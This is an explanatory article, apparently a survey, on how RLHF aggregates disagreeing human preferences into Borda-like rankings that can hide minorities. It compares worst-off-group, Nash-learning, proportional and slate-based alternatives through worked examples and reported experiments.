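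$$\sum_{y\neq x}\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)=\sum_{y\neq x}p(x,y).$$

The left side is the sum of x's predicted win rates against all its rivals, and the right side is the sum of its actual win rates. The two sums must be equal for every answer, even if the predictions for individual pairs are wrong.

Now suppose x has a higher score than z. Then x has a higher predicted chance than z of beating any third answer, and its predicted chance of beating z is above one half. So x has the higher predicted total of wins, and because predicted and actual totals match, it also has the higher actual total. The same reasoning works in reverse, so the reward model ranks answers by their total wins. This is the Borda ranking if developers compare every pair equally often.

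This shortened proof follows *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow for a small penalty on large scores, which keeps the scores finite when everyone prefers the same answer. Both proofs assume that there is enough data for chance not to affect the percentages, and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

### What happens to the forty

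In the three-answer example, the sixty majority members rank the answers A, C, B, and the forty minority members rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 comparisons against each of the other two answers. C wins 40 against A and 60 against B, while B wins 40 against each.

| Answer | Borda total | Fitted reward | Place among the sixty | Place among the forty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0.27 | 1st | 3rd |
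| C | 100 | 0 | 2nd | 2nd |
| B | 80 | −0.27 | 3rd | 1st |

A policy trained without restraint always gives A, which the forty value at 0. The table would be the same if they valued it at 0.6, because comparisons don't record how strongly people feel.

The fitted ranking agrees with the sixty on every pair and with the forty on none. A developer who used it to predict individual choices would be right 60% of the time overall, but wrong every time about the minority. The developer would see little sign of this in the training loss. The scores predict that A beats C 57% of the time and beats B 63% of the time, when the true figure is 60% in both cases. The average loss is about 0.675 per comparison, and even predicting the percentages perfectly would only lower it to 0.673.

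The scores do not show that there were two groups. Suppose instead that 20 participants rank the answers A, C, B, 40 rank them C, A, B, and 40 rank them B, A, C. Every pair again splits 60 to 40 in the same direction, so the fitted rewards are identical, even though nobody in this second population puts A last. Kim and colleagues point out more generally that pooled comparisons cannot always show how many people favour each answer.

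Pooling is less harmful when disagreement is closer to random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's departures from the average are independent between answers, follow the same distribution for each answer, and meet a mild further condition. These conditions might hold for hurried raters judging which of several summaries is clearest, but they don't hold for the sixty and the forty, who depart from the average in opposite directions on A and B.

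### A near tie

Suppose the majority has 51 members and the minority has 49. The Borda totals are then 102 for A, 100 for C and 98 for B, so the unrestrained policy always gives A. If two people move from the majority to the minority, the totals for A and B swap and the policy always gives B. Kim and colleagues use a similar two-answer case to show how small changes in the data can reverse a model's behaviour. C's total is 100 however the 100 people are split, so C never wins outright, and at an even split all three answers tie.

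The penalty for moving away from the starting policy softens this jump. The table assumes that the starting policy gives A, B and C equal probability. C receives whatever probability is left.

| Strength of penalty | 60 to 40 | 51 to 49 | 49 to 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A 100%, B 0% | A 100%, B 0% | A 0%, B 100% |
| β = 0.1 | A 93%, B under 1% | A 43%, B 25% | A 25%, B 43% |
| β = 1 | A 43%, B 25% | A 34%, B 32% | A 32%, B 34% |

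The penalty keeps the model close to its starting policy, though, which doesn't necessarily help the minority. If the starting policy gave A 70% of the time, C 28% and B 2%, even the stronger penalty would leave B at about 1%. Whether the forty see their preferred answer would then depend mostly on the text the model learned from before anyone collected their preferences.

With more answers, one can win with far less than a majority. Kim and colleagues construct a case in which each answer is the favourite of roughly the same number of people, who are indifferent between all the others. With ten answers, the favourite of slightly more than a tenth of participants can take all the probability.

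They also tested unrestrained RLHF on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. For each film, they divided its chance of being recommended by the share of people who liked it best, and reported the lowest result. RLHF scored 0, although its recommendation beat a randomly chosen film in 78% of comparisons. A policy that always recommends one film scores 0 if anyone has a different favourite.

Their tests with a small language model used DPO, which includes the penalty. DPO still scored 0 to four decimal places on questions about favourite colours with 1,000 simulated participants. On more ordinary prompts, where GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences, it scored 0.13 when the groups differed in the level of expertise they wanted and 0.38 when they differed in style. These results suggest the penalty can preserve some of a group's share, but the participants were simulated and the amount varied widely.

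### The choice of answers changes the winner

A Borda count also depends on which answers the developer includes. Suppose the pool contains two slightly worse versions of B, and everyone ranks them directly below B. The forty now place B above four other answers instead of two, and the sixty place it above two instead of none. B's total rises to 280, against 240 for A and 220 for C. B wins, although nobody has changed how they rank A, B and C. An and Du list this sensitivity to near-duplicates, or clones, among the faults that RLHF inherits from the Borda count.

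The scores also depend on how often each pair is compared. If the developer never asks anyone to compare A with C, the reward model gives them equal scores, both 0.405 above B, even though the majority prefers A to C. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this dependence on the recorded comparisons as a key limitation of RLHF. Developers usually collect comparisons between answers that the model generates, so an answer it often writes will appear in far more pairs than one it rarely writes.

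The proof also assumes that a reward model can give each answer any score, but real reward models use one function to score answers to every prompt. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) note in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward model limited to a weighted sum of fixed features cannot reproduce the Borda count. The equivalence therefore indicates what pooling tends to do, but a developer cannot use it to predict every answer's rank.

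A Borda count can also overrule a majority. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, imagine five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, red second and green third, while two rank red first, green second and blue third. Red wins by 7 points to 6, although three of the five rank blue first. The minority gets its favourite because the majority ranks it second. In the three-answer example, the forty don't get their favourite, B, because the sixty rank it last.

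### When each comparison has one rater

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend RLHF in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* against the complaint that it can pass over a majority winner such as blue. They point out that developers usually ask only one person to judge each pair of answers. Every pair then has a clear winner in the data, with no 60 to 40 splits. They show that, under this condition, the reward model gives its highest score to the majority winner if there is one.

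But the "majority" on each pair is then a single person. Suppose a developer picks one participant at random for each of the three pairs in the example. The chance of winning both comparisons is 36% for A, 24% for C and 16% for B. In the remaining 24% of cases, the three judgements form a cycle and there is no majority winner. The theorem therefore applies to the winner in the recorded data, which may differ from the winner among all 100 participants. In practice, a reward model also learns from similar prompts, so many single judgements may act like repeated votes on the same question, which would bring back the 60 to 40 split.

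If several people judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping only the majority's choice before fitting the reward model, which would make Blue win. But in the three-answer example, this would erase the forty from the data. Without a penalty on large scores, training would keep widening the gaps between the answers, so a fixed β would do less and less to keep B and C in the policy. Xiao and colleagues have a good answer to the complaint about majorities but not to the one about minorities. They accept that RLHF fails a test they call *group preference matching*, which requires a policy to reflect different groups' preferences in proportion to the groups' sizes.

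### Would a more detailed reward model help?

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) proves that giving a reward model more information about each answer, in the hope that it will deal better with disagreement, has a drawback. "Representation" here means the features that the model uses to tell answers apart, not whether people are fairly represented. "Rationalizability" means that a single set of scores can account for all the pooled percentages.

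The reward model's avoidable error has two parts. *Embedding loss* comes from features that are too coarse to distinguish answers people judge differently. *Agreement cost* comes from win percentages that no single set of scores can fit. In the three-answer example, A beats C, C beats B and A beats B, each 60% of the time. To fit the first two percentages, A's score must be 0.405 higher than C's, and C's must be higher than B's by the same amount. A's score would then be 0.811 higher than B's, which predicts that A beats B 69% of the time instead of 60%.

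Suppose the features record only whether an answer includes the majority's case. A and C both include it, so the reward model gives them the same score. It wrongly predicts an even split between them but correctly predicts that each beats B 60% of the time. Its average avoidable error is 0.0067, all of it embedding loss. With features that distinguish A from C, the error falls to 0.0022, all of it agreement cost.

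The extra detail is worth having in this case, but Dong and colleagues prove that as features become more detailed, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They found the same pattern in people's ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot conversations, and the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Their experiments used pretrained sentence encoders, so they don't show which level is best for a large commercial reward model. The proof is still a reason to doubt that better features alone will get a minority's preferences represented, because the reward model must give each response a single score for all users.

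### How badly do reward models predict minority choices?

To test directly whether pooling hides a minority, researchers could hold back some comparisons, record who made them, and measure the reward model's accuracy separately for each group. The figures for the three-answer example show why overall accuracy is not enough. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, reports that models systematically mispredict minority annotators even when they predict the majority well. This position paper is summarising work by Fleisig and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, and it gives no error rates.

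*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested a reward model called Beaver on questions designed to expose stereotypes. Beaver gave its highest score to the correct answer about 40% of the time on questions about Jewish or lesbian people, and about 50% of the time on questions about Asian people as a racial group. The differences across all the groups tested were statistically significant. But the questions were about these groups, so the results do not measure how well Beaver predicts the preferences of their members.

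*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared content-moderation models with individual annotators. When the researchers built the models' profiles from three other datasets, the models were consistently furthest from men aged 18 to 30 in sub-Saharan Africa and closest to women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania. When the profiles came from the annotators' own dataset, the pattern varied by model. This is evidence that models can match some people's judgements better than others', but moderation models classify text rather than rank a chatbot's answers.

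*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive speech. Its results suggest that training on the majority's label makes models overconfident about posts on which people disagree. Each post had only three annotators, so a lone dissenter may have held a different view or misread the post. The researchers hypothesise that reward models have the same problem, but say this still needs testing. The mathematical case that pooling can hide a minority is much stronger than the evidence about how often this happens in deployed reward models.

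### Learning a spread of scores

Instead of giving an answer one score, a reward model can estimate how widely people's scores for it vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this *distributional preference learning*. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and predicts that x beats y with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{s(x)^2+s(y)^2}}\right),$$

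where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped function. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores. In both, a wide spread is meant to indicate disagreement, and it need not disappear as the developer collects more data.

The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. They trained models on this data without labels showing which criterion the rater had used. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain. A lower value suggests more hidden context.

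| Training data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², fixed set of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture, but their figures differ so much that r² is more useful for comparing datasets than for measuring the absolute level of disagreement.

The researchers next looked at jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25% of these prompts. For the version with a fixed set of scores, the rate was 32% when the researchers ranked answers by their average score, but 13% when they ranked them by the very low end of the spread. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Estimating the disagreement reduced the problem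 only when the researchers used the estimates to mark down answers with a wide spread.

This test used two labelling instructions, which may be easier to separate than two groups of people. In the three-answer example, an ideal model would learn a wide spread for A and B and a narrow one for C. Ranking by the low end would then select C, whose lowest value is 0.6, compared with 0 for A and 0.1 for B. Like Polis's score, this ranking helps a minority block an answer it dislikes, but does not help it get its own favourite.

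However, pooled comparisons may not be enough to learn these spreads. A model that gives A a wide spread and both B and C very narrow ones can match the three 60 to 40 splits almost exactly, but it would not represent the disagreement about B. Other prompts might help correct this. A developer could also keep an anonymous identifier with each comparison and ask every participant about all three pairs, which would show that the same forty people put B first and A last.

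## Which combining rules guarantee a minority some influence?

A developer who knows that the forty exist still has to decide how much influence to give them. The developer could try to leave no group badly off, whatever its size, choose a policy that no rival policy could beat in a vote, or make each group's favourite answer appear in proportion to the group's share of the participants. Researchers have developed training methods based on all three ideas. In the three-answer example, the minority gets nothing under one of them and most of what it wants under another.

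### Helping the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from the egalitarian principle that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Their method learns a separate reward model for each group, then trains one policy to maximise

$$\min_{u}\,(\text{average } r_u)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where r_u is the reward model for group u and the penalty is the one used in ordinary RLHF. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and moves the policy towards answers that group likes. When a different group falls to the bottom, the algorithm switches to that one.

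Participants usually have no group labels, so the method infers groups from their choices. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with that many reward models. A program assigns each participant to the model that best predicts all their comparisons, retrains each model on the participants assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The comparisons must be linked by participant, but the participants can be anonymous. With two groups, the program should easily separate the sixty from the forty, because they disagree about every pair. If the developer chooses too few groups, a small group will be merged into a larger one.

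If the policy must always give the same answer, the worst-off rule picks C, because the worse-off group gets 0.6 under C, 0 under A and 0.1 under B. If the policy can mix answers, the exact optimum is to give C seven times in eight and A once in eight. The majority is the worse-off group under C, so occasionally giving A raises its score and brings both groups to about 0.61. The calculation does not use the sizes of the groups, so a minority of four would get the same result as a minority of forty.

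The rule depends on comparing one group's satisfaction with another's, and users' choices between answers can't show how the two compare. Adding a constant to every Bradley–Terry score leaves the predictions unchanged. But if the developer adds 1 to all the majority's scores, the minority looks worse off whatever the policy does, and the rule picks B instead of C. Setting each group's average score to zero makes the rule pick C again, but that is a convention that users' choices don't support.

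Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small, old language model, which they trained to write film reviews. Of the simulated preferences, 80% favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long, positive reviews, while the new method produced short, positive ones. This was an easy test, because a review can be both positive and short.

A second test used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 played two groups of users with different tastes. The table shows, for one pair of groups, how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's when judging by each group's tastes.

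| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off rule | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, first group 2 times larger | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward model, first group 6 times larger | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, first group 10 times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |

With a single reward model, training made the answers worse for the second group whenever it was in the minority. The fault was in the reward model, whose accuracy on that group's choices fell from 70% with equal groups to 42% when the other group was ten times larger. The worst-off rule avoided this without visibly worsening the first group's answers. But the evaluation used only 50 prompts, so a gap of two or three percentage points means little. The clustering placed all 60 simulated users correctly after four rounds, but they were split evenly between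 the groups, so this does not show that it could find a group of five among sixty real people.

Training several reward models takes a lot of compute, and *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives makes the training unstable. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids separate reward models by adapting DPO. It calculates the DPO loss for each group and minimises the largest one. The algorithm gives each group a weight and raises it when the group's loss is high, so that group has more influence on the next updates. It also corrects for the number of comparisons, so that a group with little data does not count for less.

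This version requires everyone's group to be known in advance. It also adds the group's name or description to the prompt, so the model can learn to give A to the sixty and B to the forty. That removes most of the conflict, provided that the prompt identifies the group asking. Without the label, the method would leave the starting policy unchanged in the example. The two groups rank the three answers in exactly opposite orders, so any change that lowers one group's loss raises the other's by at least as much, and the starting policy already has the smallest worst-group loss.

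Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Google's Gemma-2B model. One variant reduced the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served country, and narrowed the gap between countries. Egypt and Japan apparently began furthest behind, even though Japan had supplied the most data, so lack of data was not the main problem. Ramesh and colleagues trace the poor starting results to the base model, which was already worse at predicting those two countries' answers. However, the experiment treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, so it could equalise the treatment of countries while still hiding the minorities within them.

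Ramesh and colleagues warn that attending to the worst case may lower average performance. In the three-answer example, two more people might join who value A at 0, B at 0.5 and C at 0.1. If the developer treats them as a third group, the best policy for the worst-off gives B about 56% of the time and C the rest. Accommodating these two people lowers the majority's value from 0.61 to 0.32. A fake group could exploit the same weakness.

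### A contest between two policies

Nash learning from human feedback does not look for groups or give each answer a score. It sets up a game in which two policies each propose an answer to a prompt, and a randomly chosen participant picks the one they prefer. Using p(x, y) as before for the share of participants who prefer x to y, training looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,\sum_{x,y}\pi(x)\,p(x,y)\,\pi'(y).$$

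The opponent π′ is there only to expose weaknesses. The solution is a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. This approach is appealing because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, a single score for each answer cannot represent a cycle of preferences. The game can handle cycles because it uses the percentages directly.

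Voting theorists already knew the solution as a *maximal lottery*, which *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) traces to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability, chosen so that its average vote margin against any other set of probabilities is zero or more. The margin of x over y is the number of people who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that Nash learning still finds a maximal lottery when indifferent participants pick at random, because their choices add equally to both sides and leave the margin unchanged.

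A maximal lottery gives all the probability to the majority winner, if there is one. In the three-answer example, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. If a policy gives A with probability a against an opponent that always gives A, it wins half the time when it gives A and 40% of the time otherwise, so its overall win rate is 0.4 + 0.1a. This is below one half unless a is 1. The solution is therefore to give A every time, and it would be the same with 51 people in the majority. Halpern and colleagues note that the match with maximal lotteries holds when training has no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With a penalty, B and C would keep some probability, as they do in RLHF.

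Nash learning can give a minority even less influence than RLHF does. In the earlier example of five people choosing a colour, a Borda count picked red, the favourite of two people, whereas Nash learning would always pick blue, the majority winner. Nash learning is better than RLHF at resisting duplicates. Adding two slightly worse versions of B made B win under RLHF, but A still beats every version of B by 60 to 40, so Nash learning would still pick A. Halpern and colleagues also report that Nash learning has the best possible guarantee on average benefit, which matters when strength of feeling is taken into account.

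The policy mixes answers when the majorities form a cycle, as they did among the 23 voters in the first section. P beat Q by 1 vote, Q beat R by 3, and R beat P by 7. The maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so P gets 3/11, Q gets 7/11 and R gets 1/11.

| Option | Voters who rank it first | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| P | 35% | 27% |
| Q | 39% | 64% |
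| R | 26% | 9% |

R is the favourite of a quarter of the voters but would appear less than a tenth of the time. Nash learning sets the probabilities so that no rival can gain an advantage, and they match the sizes of the groups only by coincidence. When Kim and colleagues tried Nash learning on their film data, its choice beat a randomly chosen film in 77% of comparisons, but it gave at least one user's favourite film no chance of being recommended. RLHF produced almost exactly the same results.

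### Giving each group its share

The simplest proportional rule is to pick a participant at random, giving everyone an equal chance, and use their favourite answer. Theorists call this *random dictatorship*. In the three-answer example, it gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, so the minority's influence matches its share of participants. Nobody can gain by misreporting their favourite.

Kim and colleagues wanted a rule with similar guarantees that needs only pairwise comparisons. They define two new requirements, or axioms. The first, *population-proportional alignment*, concerns the share of people w(x) who rank answer x first. It requires

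$$\frac{\pi(x)}{w(x)}\geq\alpha$$

for every answer that is anybody's favourite, where α is greater than 0 and can depend on the population. If α is 1, every group gets its full share, and if α is 0.5, every group gets at least half of it.

The second axiom, *population-bounded manipulability*, limits what the supporters of x can gain if they all misreport their preferences together. However they answer, the probability of x must stay at or below

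$$\gamma_1 w(x)+\gamma_2,\qquad \gamma_1>0,\quad \gamma_1+\gamma_2=1.$$

Only a group containing the whole population can then make its favourite certain. This condition is weaker than strategyproofness, since participants may still gain something by lying. RLHF and Nash learning fail even the weakest form of both axioms.

The previous section gave two populations with identical comparisons, and the table adds a third. No rule based only on comparisons can reproduce the exact shares in all three.

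| Rankings | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 A, C, B; 40 B, C, A (the three-answer example) | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 20 A, C, B; 40 C, A, B; 40 B, A, C | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 40 A, B, C; 20 A, C, B; 40 C, B, A | 60% | 0% | 40% |

A rule that chooses B 40% of the time is exactly right for the first two populations but wrong for the third, where B is nobody's favourite.

The comparisons do put a ceiling on each share. Anyone whose favourite is x will choose x in every comparison, so the share of people who rank x first can't exceed the lowest percentage that x receives against any rival. Kim and colleagues call this ceiling u(x) and set each answer's probability in proportion to it:

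$$\pi(x)=\frac{u(x)}{\sum_y u(y)}.$$

In the three-answer example, A's lowest result is 60%, B's is 40%, and C's is also 40%, against A. These ceilings add up to 1.4, so the policy gives A about 43% of the time and B and C about 29% each. Since no group's true share is above its ceiling, each group must get at least 1/1.4, or 71%, of its share. Here, A's and B's supporters get exactly that minimum, with 43% instead of 60% for A and 29% instead of 40% for B. A developer can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons without knowing anything about the groups.

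With only two answers, the ceilings add up to 1 and the shares are exact. More answers weaken the guarantee. Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no rule based on comparisons can promise every group more than 2/M of its share in all populations. The difficulty arises when every pair of answers splits people 50 to 50. The comparisons then don't distinguish between the answers, but one answer could be the favourite of half the people and the least favourite of the other half. With 20 answers, it would get 5% when its supporters deserve 50%. In simulations with moderately varied rankings of 20 answers, the average guarantee was higher, at 34% of a group's share.

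Near-duplicates also remain a problem. Suppose B has a twin that everyone considers equally good, so that participants split evenly between the two. Both versions have a ceiling of 40%, and together they now receive 44% of the probability, compared with 33% for A. Under random dictatorship, they would have shared the forty participants' 40%.

The rule's general cap on manipulation is (w + 1)/2, so a group of 40% can never push its favourite above 70%. A more precise cap, u/(u + 1 − w), gives 40% for B and 60% for A in this example. Either group can reach its cap by pretending to rank C last, which makes C's ceiling zero. But doing so would lower the minority's value from 0.46 to 0.36 and the majority's from 0.50 to 0.46, because both would lose the compromise. The cap limits how often a group's favourite appears and doesn't measure how well the group does.

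### How well did proportional training work?

Guaranteeing a minority a share conflicts with choosing the majority winner. If 60 people prefer x and 40 prefer y, a guaranteed share requires that y sometimes appears, but choosing the majority winner requires that it never does. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting, κ here, that multiplies each ceiling u by exp(κu). When κ is 0, the rule is as proportional as the comparisons allow. As κ grows, the policy concentrates on the answer with the highest ceiling, which is the majority winner if there is one.

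They tested the new rule on the film rankings. At κ = 0, every film's supporters received at least 49% of their share, compared with a minimum of 0 under RLHF and Nash learning, but the recommended film beat a random one only 60% of the time, against 78% for RLHF. Misreporting raised the probability of a group's favourite by an average of 0.061 under RLHF, 0.012 under Nash learning, and less than 0.001 under the new rule at κ = 1.

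The results with a language model, a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, were much weaker. On questions about favourite colours, the worst-served group received 9% of its share at κ = 0 and 2% at κ = 0.0001. Such a small change in κ should barely change the target policy, so much of the difference probably comes from the training process. Two further tests used simulated populations split 80 to 20, where exact proportionality is possible in theory. The worst-served group received 50% of its share when the groups wanted different styles, but only 14% when they wanted different levels of expertise, compared with 13% under DPO. If the worst-served group was the minority, its preferred level would have appeared about 3% of the time instead of 20%. Kim and colleagues attribute some of the shortfall to GPT-4.1's errors in classifying the answers, and they describe the experiments as initial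 evidence. The mathematics of the rule is sound, but a trained model may not follow it closely.

### A fair share can be worse than a compromise

The next table gives each rule's result in the three-answer example when everyone answers truthfully. It leaves out the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

| Rule | A | B | C | Value to majority | Value to minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
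| RLHF or Nash learning | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.70 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Kim and colleagues | 43% | 29% | 29% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Worst-off group, mixing allowed | 12.5% | 0% | 87.5% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Worst-off group, one answer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Random dictatorship gives the minority exactly its share of the outcomes, but all 100 participants would be better off with C. The rule uses only first choices, so it treats an acceptable compromise the same as an answer that everyone dislikes. The rule of Kim and colleagues does better for both groups, but only because its inputs leave open the possibility that some people like C best. Their axiom protects only first choices, and they leave lower-ranked preferences to future work.

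Proportional rules can take compromises into account. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) studies two voting methods that give each group its share when the groups have nothing in common and choose a compromise when one exists. One of them, the *Nash Lottery*, is related to Nash learning only by name. It uses ratings to find the probabilities that maximise the sum of the logarithms of each person's average value. Logarithms fall steeply near zero, so leaving anyone with almost nothing sharply reduces the sum. With the values in the three-answer example, the method gives C every time. Without C, it would give A 53% of the time and B 47%.

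Their other method, *MaxParC*, uses conditional promises. A participant who rates C at 80 agrees to support it as long as fewer than 80% of participants refuse. A program works out who supports which options, draws one ballot at random, and chooses the most widely supported option among those supported by the participant who cast it. If both groups rate C at 80, everyone supports it and C is certain to win. If the forty rate everything except B at 0, they keep their 40% chance of getting B. The method protects a group's share of the chance to decide, and lets its members use that share on options other than their favourite.

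Heitzig and Simmons compared such methods with common voting rules in over 2.5 million simulated decisions. On a scale where a voter's least preferred option scores 0 and their favourite scores 100, average satisfaction was about 67 for four common majority methods, 61 for the Nash Lottery and MaxParC, and 57 for random dictatorship. Most simulated voters preferred the majority methods' results, as one would expect. The simulations concerned small group decisions, not language models. The Nash Lottery and MaxParC also require ratings or conditional promises, which ordinary comparison datasets lack.

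### Should an answer depend on a draw?

Proportional rules work badly for questions that have right answers. If 95% of participants prefer the correct dose of a medicine and 5% prefer a wrong one, a proportional rule gives the wrong dose in one conversation out of twenty. Majority voting is much better here because the disagreement comes from a mistake, not from different values. Proportional rules make sense only where a developer has reason to think that people who disagree are not simply wrong, so the developer would first have to separate these prompts from factual ones. Participants may well disagree about which prompts are factual, too.

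A tiny group may also want something harmful. If 3% of participants favour an answer that encourages violence, exact proportionality produces that answer 3% of the time. The worst-off rule could be more dangerous, because it counts a group of three people as much as a group of ninety-seven if the clustering identifies the smaller group. One remedy is to raise κ. In a choice between two answers, a κ of 5 reduces a view held by 5% of people to less than 0.1% of the output, while a view held by 40% still gets about 20%. But raising κ suppresses every rare view, so a small religious community would lose its influence along with the people who favour violence. The better remedy is to exclude harmful answers before applying any rule. The decision about which answers to exclude then matters at least as much as the rule, and so far only developers have made that decision.

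The most common complaint about a proportional rule is that users would get a random viewpoint. Two people could ask the same question and receive opposite answers, and a majority member in the example would get B, which they value at 0.1, four times in ten. But language models already vary their answers. Under ordinary RLHF, how often each answer appears depends partly on the starting policy, while a proportional rule would at least give a reason for those frequencies.

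Heitzig and Simmons accept that chance is unsuitable for some decisions. They say few people would let a coin decide which of two newlyweds rules the household, but that tossing one for each small everyday decision is more reasonable because the stakes are lower and the advantages even out. By this reasoning, chance suits a model's answers better when one person asks it hundreds of questions than when someone asks only whether to leave their husband, and gets no benefit from other people having received different advice. Heitzig and Simmons also note that a proportional rule can divide things other than the probability of winning, such as a budget or the seats in a parliament. A developer could similarly divide the space in an answer several paragraphs long.

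## Can one answer, or a small set of answers, speak for several groups?

Answer C in the three-answer example divides its space between the two groups' cases. A model that can write such an answer does not need to choose between A and B by a draw, but the answer has to be good enough to improve on the draw. Under random dictatorship, which is that draw, a majority member gets 0.46 on average and a minority member 0.36. C is worth more than that to both groups, but a vague two-sided answer that both valued at 0.3 would leave everyone worse off.

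Two-sided answers work best when users want to understand a dispute, such as whether to lower the voting age. They help less when the model has to act. An agent that manages someone's email must either send a message or not send it. A model asked for a satirical poem about a prophet can describe the disagreement about mocking religion, but it still has to write the poem or decline.

Even where a two-sided answer fits, someone has to decide how much space each side gets. In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) imagine nine people who hold one opinion and a tenth who holds the opposite. They think giving both opinions equal space could be highly misleading to readers, and their method would give the nine people's opinion 90% of the words. That is a sensible rule for reporting what people think but a worse one for explaining an argument, because an unpopular case may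 take just as long to explain as a popular one.

Always giving balanced answers may also have a drawback. Gârbacea cites research in which nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral on contested questions after people had used language models extensively. Someone who wanted help stating their own view would see this as a loss.

### Statements that each stand for an equal share of people

A developer can also keep several statements, each representing some of the participants. Polis's group-aware score favours statements that every group accepts, but a set of statements can include some that most people reject. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to choose such a set, called a *slate*, which can include statements that no participant wrote.

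The method uses a language model to predict how highly a participant would rate a statement, based on what that participant has written, and to write new statements. Given a set of people and a number r, the model tries to produce the statement whose r-th highest rating among them is as high as possible. If r equals the number of people, the aim is to please the least satisfied person. If r is small, the aim is to find a statement that a small group likes very much.

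The slate should satisfy a condition called *balanced justified representation*. Suppose there are n participants and k statements on the slate, and write u_i(s) for participant i's rating of statement s. It must be possible to assign each participant i a statement ω(i) from the slate, with n/k participants per statement (give or take rounding), so that no group S, statement s and threshold θ meet all three of these conditions:

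$$|S|\ge \frac{n}{k},\qquad u_i(s)\ge\theta \text{ for all } i\in S,\qquad u_i(\omega(i))<\theta \text{ for all } i\in S.$$

The statement s can be any statement, including one nobody has written yet. In words, if a group is large enough to deserve a statement and its members all rate some statement at θ or above, the slate must give at least one of them a statement that they rate at θ or above.

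With 100 participants and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. Suppose the participants form five groups of 20, and each group has a statement that its members rate at 6 out of 6 and everyone else rates at 1. A slate containing all five statements satisfies the condition. If the slate omits one group's statement, and no one in that group rates any other statement on the slate at 6, the slate fails because all 20 members fall below a threshold that they could have reached together.

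Fish and colleagues build the slate one statement at a time. With 100 people and five statements to choose, the language model first looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is highest. The program adds that statement to the slate, sets aside the 20 people who like it most, and repeats the process with the remaining 80, then 60, 40 and 20. Fish and colleagues prove that the slate always satisfies the condition if the language model performs both of its tasks perfectly.

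In the three-answer example, the number of places on the slate determines which answers appear.

| Places on the slate | People per place | Slate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | C |
| 2 | 50 | A, C |
| 5 | 20 | B, B, A, A, A |

With one place, the process picks C, the answer that is best for the least satisfied participant. With two, it first picks A, because 50 people value A at 0.7, and sets aside 50 majority members. C best suits the remaining ten majority members and forty minority members, so it takes the second place. With five places, the majority gets three and the minority two, and C is no longer picked. Compromise answers like C are needed only when the slate is too small to represent each opinion exactly.

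The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. If the minority had 39 members instead of 40, a slate with four places for A and one for B would also pass. It would leave 19 minority members with an answer they value at 0, one fewer than the number needed to complain. For a group of exactly 20, the guarantee ensures only that at least one member reaches the threshold. The process usually does better than this minimum, but it is not certain to.

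### Testing the slate on opinions about abortion

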